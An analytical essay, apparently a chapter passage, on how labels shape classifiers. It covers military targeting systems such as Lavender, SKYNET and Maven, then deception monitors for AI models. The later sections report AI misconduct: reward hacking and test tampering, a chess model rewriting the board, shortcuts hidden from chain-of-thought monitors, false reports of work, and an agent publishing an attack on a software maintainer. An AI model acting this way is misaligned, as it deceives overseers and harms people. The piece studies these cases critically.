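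SKYNET flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept (2015) reported that the US government had apparently already identified him as a member of al-Qaeda. It found no evidence in the slides to explain why. A journalist who travels to interview militants may well look like a courier in phone records, so the classifier could have been working as the NSA intended. But if analysts had misjudged Zaidan, flagging him would still have counted as a success under the NSA's measure.

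Nobody outside the government has established whether SKYNET ever guided a strike. The slides don't support Ars Technica's 2016 suggestion that it might have contributed to thousands of innocent deaths. They describe preliminary results from a search for couriers, whom an agency hunting al-Qaeda's leaders would often rather follow than kill. They also list the courier models as one tool among many, with a person evaluating the results.

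According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, such analysis was probably one of several sources for the people choosing targets, but nobody can tell without more transparency how much weight it carried. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, Zaidan alleged that SKYNET had led to his inclusion on a kill list. The court dismissed him from the case because he lacked standing, according to Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump*, so the lawsuit didn't settle how the government had used the programme.

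### How Lavender learned

Treating everyone outside a short list as harmless works for couriers, but less well for a large armed group, because the supposedly harmless examples then include many unidentified members. The Israeli army faced this problem in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a system that rated nearly every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

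In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a talk about a tool for "finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. A standard version works like this:

1. Analysts supply a list of people whom they consider members of the group. These are the positive examples.
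2. Everyone else is unlabelled, which covers both harmless people and members the analysts have missed.
3. A classifier learns to tell listed people from unlisted ones. For someone with cues x, it estimates P(S = 1 | x), where S is 1 for a person on the list.
4. The developer estimates c, the share of all members who are on the list, and divides by it: P(Y = 1 | x) = P(S = 1 | x) / c.
5. Officers rank everyone by the result and choose a cut-off.

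Suppose a town has 2,000 members of the group and the analysts have listed 500 of them, so c is 0.25. If 400 men share some pattern of phone calls and 60 of them are on the list, the classifier gives each man a 0.15 chance of being listed. Dividing by 0.25 gives a 0.60 chance of membership, or about 240 members among the 400. The analysts had listed only 60 of these, so the estimate implies about 180 members they didn't know about.

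The division gives the right answer only if everyone on the list is a member and the listed members resemble the unlisted ones. Suppose the town also has 400 civil defence workers, who all make similar calls, and analysts have wrongly added 50 of them to the list. The classifier gives each worker a 0.125 chance of being listed, which the division turns into a 0.50 chance of membership. A cut-off just below 0.50 would then mark all 400 workers as militants.

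The assumption about resemblance also looks doubtful in Gaza. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that before the war Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives, the people the army now wanted to find. A model trained on the operatives the army had tracked would flag people who behaved like them, and low-ranking fighters might behave differently.

The process can find real members when its assumptions hold, so Human Rights Watch understates its value in objecting that it relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But nobody can tell from a list of suspects whether those assumptions hold, because careful and careless analysts could produce the same list.

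The cues could also lose their meaning once the war began. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar "target machine" and gives examples of suspicious features, such as changing phones every few months or moving house often. Suppose 25 per cent of militants and 1 per cent of other people moved often before the war, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25. If bombing then forces 80 per cent of each group to move often, the ratio falls to 1, but a model trained on pre-war data will still treat frequent moves as suspicious. It isn't publicly known whether Lavender used these features.

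### Lavender's labels and its error rate

One of +972 Magazine's sources had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender. He said the team "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely" and included civil defence workers in the training data. It also used data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. He worried that Lavender would therefore mark other people who communicated in the same way.

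B. described a similar problem in the system's results. He said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the system began to bring up civil defence staff and police officers. This is the closest the public record comes to showing that a targeting model inherited a mistake from its labels. But both accounts are anonymous, and B. blamed the definition in use at the time, not the training data. Rescue workers and militants may also have similar contacts, so even a model trained on accurate labels could sometimes confuse them.

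The people who wrote the labels also might not call this a mistake. If the army regarded everyone who worked for Hamas's security ministry as an operative, the model learned the army's definition correctly. The word "affiliated" raised the same difficulty in the boat strikes.

The best-known figure for Lavender is an error rate of 10 per cent. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and agreed with it in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the evidence behind each name. The sample was large enough to estimate the rate of agreement, but the 90 per cent is hard to interpret for other reasons.

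The staff compared Lavender's output with their own judgement, so the figure measures agreement between the model and its overseers. If a tenth of the people they confirmed were really civil defence workers or police, the true precision would be 81 per cent. The staff also checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* similarly describes Lavender as wrong in about 10 per cent of cases "even by its own lax criteria".

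The army also kept changing the cut-off. B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 90 per cent of them militants, and lowering the cut-off added another 17,000, 60 per cent of them militants. Precision across the whole list would fall to 76 per cent, but the people involved would still remember it as 90 per cent.

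According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If 90 per cent of them were militants, it had found about 33,300 militants. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), which had early access to the same testimony, gives pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 for Hamas's military wing. The figures are compatible, because Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad and the estimates are rough, but a precision of 90 per cent would mean that the system had found nearly every militant.

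B. thought that most of Lavender's mistakes happened instead when a militant gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army bombed the new owner at home. Better training labels would not prevent this, because the rating might be right about the phone's previous owner.

### Twenty-second reviews

B. told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each supposed junior operative before approving a strike, mainly to confirm from the voice that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman marked as a target was an error, because the armed groups' military wings had no women. B. said he had "zero added value" apart from being a stamp of approval.

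Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are militants, 80 are harmless men and 20 are women. Checking for a male voice removes the women and raises precision from 90 to about 92 per cent. The 80 harmless men pass, and each now has a person's approval on record. If a developer later trained on those approvals, the approvals would look like independent confirmation of the model's output, and the feedback loop described earlier could begin. None of the officers said that the army had retrained Lavender this way.

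B. nevertheless defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This is a serious argument because grief and anger make people inconsistent, and Goldberg's equations supported much the same one. But Lavender would apply a loose definition of an operative as consistently as a strict one, and it did not remove the pressure from commanders who, according to B., shouted at officers to produce more targets.

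The Israeli military rejects this account. It told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It told +972 Magazine that an analyst independently examines every target.

The statement about the technology is hard to reconcile with the 2023 talk, in which an army officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The statement about human review is harder to assess. The same officer stressed that people made the final decisions, and only the army has the records that would show how long they took. The anonymous accounts are not fully consistent either. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two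 weeks into the war. If both are right, few of those strikes can have depended on that approval.

### Project Maven in Barisha and Somalia

The Pentagon and its contractors first trained Project Maven's algorithms to recognise objects such as vehicles in drone video. Objects are easier to label than intent because a labeller can usually see them. The programme also aimed to combine these detections with other data for pattern-of-life analysis. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, draws on a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe the programme's early use.

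During the US special forces' night raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby, in the Syrian village of Barisha, that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

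Maven correctly detected a vehicle. People apparently judged that the vehicle was a threat, so Barisha isn't a case of a model learning a faulty verdict about intent. But it does show how an accurate detector can increase the number of mistakes. If a commander attacks one in ten of the harmless vehicles he sees, a system that shows him twice as many will double the number he attacks, even if his judgement stays the same.

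Maven's early detections were often wrong too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book reports that the first models' accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the models had been trained on thousands of hours of video from there.

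The military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), published in The Intercept, compares Airwars' records for the two years before and after. The first three rows of this table come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the last row is derived from them.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
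| Civilians killed, at a minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths rose by a factor of about 3.2. The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3. Most of the increase therefore came from more frequent strikes, which Maven might have made easier but which commanders could also have chosen for other reasons.

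In March 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the declaration replaced the Obama-era standard of near certainty with the rules the military used in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes.

American attacks in Somalia surged in April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, according to Amnesty's findings in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times as many as the year before. On 12 November 2017 a strike killed three men who had been irrigating fields and had lain down under a tree to sleep. Eighteen people told Amnesty that none of the men belonged to al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group that the United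 States was fighting (The Intercept, 2019). Maven had not yet arrived, so it can't have contributed to that mistake.

The looser rules therefore applied for only about a third of the "before" period but apparently for all of the "after" period. One would expect more strikes, and less careful ones, in the later years even if Maven had no effect. The rise in the share of strikes with civilian casualties could also be due to chance. If the shares were 9 of 64 strikes before and about 32 of 153 after, a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed.

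It would be fairer to leave out the months before April 2017, or to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that didn't. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi concedes that establishing its role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". Shabibi is justified in saying that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm. Palantir, which makes the system's main software, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the Somali figures don't support that claim either.

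Somalia also shows how few of a model's mistakes official records can reveal. In 2019 US Africa Command said it had carried out 110 strikes since June 2017 without killing or injuring any civilians. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while US forces had by then admitted five. A developer who used the command's 2019 assessment as ground truth would have recorded no false positives.

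Even that source is no longer available. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, although the command acknowledged 106 strikes in roughly the first eleven months of 2026.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 American forces hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning lessons and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. Accounts of the attack have largely blamed outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) disputes the claim about AI. He argues that large language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that the attack resulted from decisions people had made over many years.

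An outdated entry in a target database is a different fault from a model learning bad labels. The entry can be accurate when an analyst writes it and wrong ten years later because the building's use has changed. Checking the site again would correct that error, but not a model that had learned to mistake rescue workers for militants.

### What these systems can settle

Lavender supports the view that a model copies its overseers' mistakes, provided that the source from the data science team is right. Civil defence workers were reportedly among both its labelled examples and the people it flagged. Positive-unlabelled learning also explains how a few wrong labels could lead a model to flag everyone who resembled the mislabelled people. SKYNET is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown which of its labels were wrong. But the NSA selected its extra examples from analysts' reports and judged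 the results partly by whether analysts were already watching the same phones, so a model that faithfully copied the analysts' habits would have scored well.

Neither system has been shown to judge better than its analysts, though both may have done so. A classifier that found real militants missing from the original list would have improved on it, and the army may know of many such cases. To show an improvement, the army would need to take people on whom Lavender and the analysts disagreed and find out whether they were militants. The sample of several hundred can't show this, because staff used their own opinion to decide what counted as an error.

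None of these models shows any sign of having learned to exploit a judge, and they had no opportunity to, because they classified existing people and objects. Where the results seem worse than careful analysts would have produced, the reported causes were mostly human decisions to lower a cut-off, shorten a review or loosen the rules for a strike.

The NSA has not published what happened to the phones SKYNET flagged. The Israeli army has not released Lavender's training list, its cut-offs or the sample behind the 90 per cent figure, and the Pentagon keeps most of Maven's role in individual strikes secret. With these records, researchers could measure how closely each model agreed with its overseers. They could measure how often the judgements were correct only in cases where someone had also found out who the targets were, which the army responsible may never have tried to do after an air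 strike on a family home or a remote road.

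## When people label the intent of AI systems

SKYNET and Lavender applied analysts' judgements to people. Researchers now make similar judgements about AI models. They read a record of what a model wrote and did, and decide whether it was trying to deceive someone. Their verdicts can train or test automated monitors, which then search for deception in records that nobody has time to read.

Suppose a coding model tells its user that it ran a test, and the log shows that it didn't. The log proves the statement false, but it may not show whether the model was trying to mislead the user.

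### How transcripts get their labels

A transcript contains the instructions a model received, its answer and any actions it took, such as deleting a file. It often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Researchers label transcripts in several ways:

- They give the model a fact and a reason to deny it, and label any answer that contradicts the fact as deceptive.
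- They look in the chain of thought for a stated plan to deceive.
- They have people, or another model following written rules, read the transcript and score it.

A monitor can be a language model that reads transcripts, or it can be a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works. If a is the list of those numbers, a simple probe calculates

q(a) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

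where training fits the weights w and b to the labels. Like the classifiers described earlier, the probe estimates the chance that a labeller would say "deceptive". If the labellers count play-acting as deception, the probe learns to detect play-acting.

### What one transcript leaves open

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test such a monitor. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. They contrast this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

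Researchers can't tell from a single transcript whether a model was acting out of habit or following a plan, because both can produce the same words. The difference is in what the model would have done in other circumstances, so researchers have to change the circumstances and run the model again.

Suppose a model lies about its work in 80 per cent of runs, and researchers then tell the model that the reader has already seen the full log. A model that lies out of habit would still lie 80 per cent of the time, but one that lies to mislead the reader might now do so only 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, two lies in ten new runs would be 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely from a model that lies to mislead as from one that lies out of habit.

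Smith and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might have been planning to get past the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording. They think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say only further investigation could settle the question.

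Role-play makes intent harder to label. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. There has been a breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a thriller-like scene that described the agent's posture and gaze and had the agent assure the president that all was well. This would count as dishonest under MASK's rules, but a novelist who writes the same scene isn't lying.

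When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see such instructions in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. When asked who had probably written them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted the suspicion, so the answers don't prove that the model regarded the scene as fiction while writing it.

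Instructions can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. A labeller who knows that the model is Gemini would mark "I am Qwen" as a lie, but it may be an honest mistake that the researchers caused. For the same reason, the rerun with the extra line about the log is informative only if that line changes only what the model expects the reader to know.

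These difficulties all arise because observers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. Someone who knows what an agent believes and wants can often predict what it will do, and someone who knows what it wants and does can often work out what it believes. Observers of animals can usually assume a wish for food or safety. The drone analysts had a similar advantage, since they knew that the people in the convoy probably wanted to stay alive.

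### Labels that avoid the question of intent

One workaround is to label statements that a model believes to be false and ignore why it made them. This requires less evidence than proving that the model had a plan, but someone still has to establish what the model believes, and role-play remains hard to label.

The chain of thought seems to give more direct evidence of intent. If it contains a plan to deceive the user, the label "deceptive" is usually safe. But a labeller who relies on it will mark every deception that the model doesn't write down as honest, and a monitor trained on those labels may learn only to recognise words about deceiving people. Smith and colleagues thought that the models of 2025 could rarely carry out complicated deceptions without writing them down, but expected this to become less true as models improved.

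Researchers can also train a model to deceive so that they know the label in advance, but they know for certain only how they trained it. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have acquired a reflex without any wish to mislead her. Training a model on invented documents sometimes implants a false belief and sometimes doesn't, and if the researchers have also trained the model to conceal the belief, they can't find out whether it has the belief by asking it.

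Studying models in ordinary use removes the artificial scenario but adds more innocent explanations for their behaviour. The last option is to train a monitor on simple cases and hope it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they object that nobody could tell without some reliable examples of strategic deception to test it on.

For many purposes, a developer could label something narrower than intent, such as whether a model reported a test it never ran. That is a matter of fact, like whether a boat was carrying cocaine, and a monitor that catches false reports is useful whatever the reason for them. But Smith and colleagues worry most about a model that behaves well because it expects to be watched. These labels wouldn't help there, because the model's transcripts might contain no false reports.

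### Washoe, Nim and research on scheming

Researchers use "scheming" to mean a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users don't share. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

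A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her keepers took this as an original phrase. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped for similar results, recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim with the signs they expected. In his longest "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. Terrace's simpler explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until the food arrived.

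Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. The research relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes results in language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. In one well-known story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. Accounts of it often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In a study of deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so the result could mean only that models follow instructions.

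Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals, such as finishing a task and allowing someone to shut it down, and report how often it picks the alarming one. As a control, researchers could set up the same conflict over something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model's choices are just as inconsistent there, its inconsistency over shutdown is little evidence of self-preservation.

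The criticism doesn't refute every result. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated at chess, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. They also credit the field with publishing its code and data, which lets critics rerun the experiments. They warn that a close-knit group worried about dangerous AI will tend to find it through motivated reasoning. That warning has some force, but companies that sell models have a reason to err in the other direction.

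Some researchers who study scheming had already limited their claims. One paper describes an experiment in which a model made an illegal trade and then hid it from its manager. The paper calls the result an "existence proof" and draws no conclusion about how common such behaviour is. This answers the complaint about anecdotes, since one case is enough to prove that something exists, but not the complaint about role-play, since a model that was only playing a role would not be a real case.

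Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) respond more fully in *Scheming in the wild*. They accept that experiments may push models into bad behaviour and can't show how often it happens elsewhere, but they still regard the findings as signs of a serious danger. To address these limits, they look for scheming outside the laboratory.

### Counting incidents on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched X for posts in which people shared screenshots of AI behaviour or links to conversations. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, where 5 meant that a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than a mundane one. 895 posts scored at least 5. After removing duplicates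 and experiments, the team counted 698 incidents.

The scoring rules required Claude to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. The American military reportedly used the opposite default for the men it killed in Operation Haymaker.

To check the scores, two people separately rated 52 of the posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Claude's agreement with the average of their scores was 0.77, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe as exceeding the agreement between the two people. The comparison flatters the model, because averaging removes some of each person's random error. If a third person agreed with each reviewer at 0.70 and used the scale in the same way, their agreement with the average would be

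2 × 0.70 / (1 + 0.85) ≈ 0.76,

where 0.85 is the spread of the averaged scores relative to one person's. Claude therefore did about as well as another competent reader would have done. It was also the best of nine models that the team had tried on the same 52 posts.

This check measures agreement with overseers, as the Israeli army's check of Lavender did. All the raters saw the same post, so a convincing fake could have fooled them all. The sample is also far too small to test for something so rare, since only 895 of the 183,420 posts, about 0.5 per cent, scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave such a score to one irrelevant post in 400, about 450 of those 895 would be false positives. Even if it made no errors on 52 irrelevant posts, its error rate on such posts could still be above 5 per cent.

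The label "scheming-related" is also broader than the paper's title suggests, because it includes behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, which allowed for partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. In the highest-scoring case, a volunteer who maintains a widely used software library rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. Evidence from outside the study includes the maintainer's own account and the agent's instructions, which its owner released and which had not asked for anything of the kind. The behaviour was alarming but not covert, since the post was public.

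Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. False positives at a constant rate would have grown no faster than the posts, so they can't explain the rise. Wider use of agents that can delete files and publish text might explain it. The data can't separate this from a change in the models' behaviour, because nobody knows how many conversations produced nothing worth posting.

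### Proposed signatures of an autonomous AI

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes signatures that might help an outside observer recognise an AI acting beyond human control. The signatures are based on timing, on how the system makes decisions and on what it produces.

They build on a formula from research on testing AI:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is a behaviour, π is the situation and θ stands for the system's hidden properties, such as its real goal. A tester keeps the system fixed, changes the situation and measures how the probability of the behaviour changes. Someone monitoring a live network has to wait for the situation to change by itself, and so loses the main advantage of an experiment. To tell an autonomous AI from one that a person is directing, the observer would also need to know how often each produces the behaviour, and nobody has measured either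 rate.

Bollinger and colleagues checked the signatures by interviewing three experts, who all doubted that timing would be reliable. An AI can work through the night at inhuman speed, but a capable one could work only during office hours. An observer who treated both patterns as suspicious would repeat the Uruzgan crew's mistake about rifles. Bollinger and colleagues avoid this by giving timing little weight.

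The experts preferred signs in the output, such as work far more thorough than the task requires, or sophisticated methods used on a trivial target. A human attacker might disguise one function in a program, whereas an AI might disguise the whole program. But a criminal who asks an AI agent to disguise one function might also get a fully disguised program. Thoroughness may therefore be evidence that an AI did the work, but not of whether anyone told it to. One of the experts thought that people and AI working together might become the normal form of attack.

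As Bollinger and colleagues say, there is no confirmed case of an AI carrying out an attack of its own accord, so they had nothing to test the signatures on. Their signatures come from reasoning about what such an AI would do, whereas those used in Pakistan came from watching groups that existed. The AI signatures could fail if an AI did something else. Bollinger and colleagues suggest releasing autonomous agents in controlled environments to see which signs appear.

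### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a cue no longer matched the conduct it stood for. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's chain of thought. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with a test. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

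Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The table shows what this would mean for a model that started with 100 shortcuts, if that number grew in line with the number of suspicious features.

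| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted the telltale words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. A person labelling transcripts by their reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end.

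In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, the affected run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model. The figures don't show that the model was trying to hide anything. As with the loan summaries, training may only have made the penalised words rarer, and calling that concealment would be another unchecked label of intent.

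A model's reasoning can also differ from what it does when nobody penalises shortcuts in the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described properly solving the problem. This happened when the researchers added a common training term that discourages a model from moving far from its earlier behaviour.

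### Reruns, internal access and adaptation

Researchers can run the same case on an AI model a thousand times, changing one sentence each time, and keep the full text of every run. Nobody could repeat the Uruzgan convoy's journey with the passengers knowing that a drone was overhead. Intent should therefore be easier to establish for an AI than for a stranger seen from the air, as long as researchers do rerun the case. Someone with only a screenshot from X usually can't, because the exact model, instructions and files may no longer be available.

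Researchers can also look inside a model, which no analyst can do with a driver. A probe for deception will work on new cases only if something recognisable happens inside the model whenever it deceives. Smith and colleagues warn that there may be no such consistent pattern. A chess program can repeatedly play a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding good moves, without any internal component that represents that attack. Even when a probe finds a signal, researchers need correctly labelled cases to learn whether it indicates deception or only role-play.

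Despite these advantages, a model can adapt to its overseers far more directly than a militant can. Fighters who learn that drones look for rifles may hide them, but they have to guess what else the analysts are looking for. When developers train a model on a monitor's verdicts, every verdict adjusts the model, and any exploitable error in the monitor can shape the model's later behaviour.

Some models also refer to their overseers while working on a task. OpenAI has published the reasoning of a model that had been told not to use code. The model considered whether anyone would find out if it did, concluded that its use of the tool would be visible, and decided to obey. A labeller who saw only the final answer would record that the model obeyed. To learn whether it would have obeyed without being observed, researchers would have to convince it that nobody was looking, which is difficult when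 models recognise test scenarios.

One response is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn, who researches scheming, describes reinforcement learning that rewarded a model only for its actions, not its reasoning. He wants to put as little pressure on the chain of thought as possible, because otherwise the model may learn to trick its grader. His team still applied some pressure, because an earlier stage of training had also taught the model what to write in its reasoning.

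## Whether the labels can be corrected

Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training stops a model from exploiting them, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. To correct labels, a developer needs at least some cases in which somebody has found out what was true. Researchers can often get closer to the truth about an AI model by running the case again, but after an armed force attacks someone, people can find out what was true only if evidence survives and somebody is willing to look at it.

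### How armed forces count the dead

The source who leaked the slides on Operation Haymaker said the military recorded dead men as enemies unless evidence showed otherwise. Under such a rule, every case that nobody investigates gets the original verdict as its label.

If analysts are wrong about 40 of 100 men killed, and evidence later clears two of the 40, the record shows 98 enemies and two civilians. Precision appears to be 98 per cent when it is really 60. In general,

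recorded error rate = true error rate × share of mistakes that someone uncovers,

which here is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. An armed force can therefore lower its recorded error rate by choosing targets more carefully or by investigating less, and the record looks the same either way.

The Pentagon's published legal reasoning comes closest to an official defence of this rule. In 2015 The Intercept quoted the department's new law-of-war manual, which rejected a legal presumption that people of doubtful status are civilians. The department wrote that such a presumption might demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified, includes that presumption. The department revised its guidance in July 2023, so the quotation shows its view in 2015, not its current rule.

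The manual's argument has some force for a commander under fire, who may lose soldiers by waiting for certainty, but much less for a clerk recording the strike afterwards, who endangers nobody by writing "unknown". That label would also be better for a developer, who could leave the case out of training.

US Africa Command has rejected most of the claims of civilian harm it received. A document that The Intercept obtained in 2019 lists 14 such claims from Somalia in 2018, of which the command judged two credible. It rejected one about a strike on 2 August 2018, after which it announced that it had killed four terrorists. The command's internal summary describes only two of the four men as armed and cites "circumstantial factors" linking three of them to al-Shabaab. It gives no such link for the fourth man, whom the command also counted as a terrorist.

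Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the strike and concluded that the dead included a businessman and two well-diggers. The command replied by criticising a report on a Somali website that it considers sympathetic to al-Shabaab. The command may have been right to distrust the website, but that doesn't justify dismissing witnesses Amnesty found independently.

Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa until June 2017, said that the military treated any man of fighting age as a legitimate target if he was with suspected militants in an area it considered sympathetic to them. The command disputed this but wouldn't describe its standard, citing operational security. If Bolduc is right and the command counts the dead by the same rule, the count can't reveal a mistake in the rule.

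Some labels change. Africa Command first said that a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it acknowledged that a woman and a child had died, and in 2025 it added a teenage boy. Human rights and other civil society groups had supplied new information, and reviewers had re-examined the video with new methods and interviewed more people. A developer who stored the original label in 2018 would have had to update it twice by 2025.

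### The Pentagon's report of August 2026

The boy's death appears in the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which the Department of War sent to Congress in August 2026. The report covers 2025, when the boat strikes began. US Southern Command, which runs the strikes, found no incident in which it had "more likely than not" harmed civilians. According to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026), the strikes killed more than 120 people that year.

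The review process seems reasonable as written. Reviewers must not have taken part in the strike, and they compare the reasons to believe that civilians were harmed with the reasons to believe they were not. The process can also attribute large numbers of civilian deaths to strikes, as it did with 153 deaths in three strikes in Yemen, including 68 at what Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) identifies as a migrant detention centre.

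For the boats, the count depends heavily on the definition of a civilian casualty. The department excludes civilians who have lost their legal protection by engaging in hostilities. If reviewers accepted the Trump administration's view that the crews are lawful targets, they could count zero civilian casualties without learning anything new about any of the boats. The department doesn't explain how Southern Command reached its finding, but it refers readers to the legal definitions of civilians and combatants.

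The threshold also hides uncertainty. If each of 30 strikes had a 30 per cent chance of having killed a civilian, we would expect about nine to have done so, but none would meet a test of "more likely than not". Turse reports that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed on 2 September 2025 may have been victims of human trafficking. That doesn't strictly contradict the published figure of zero, because "may have been" can mean a probability well below one half, but a developer who stored only the zero would have no record of the officer's doubt.

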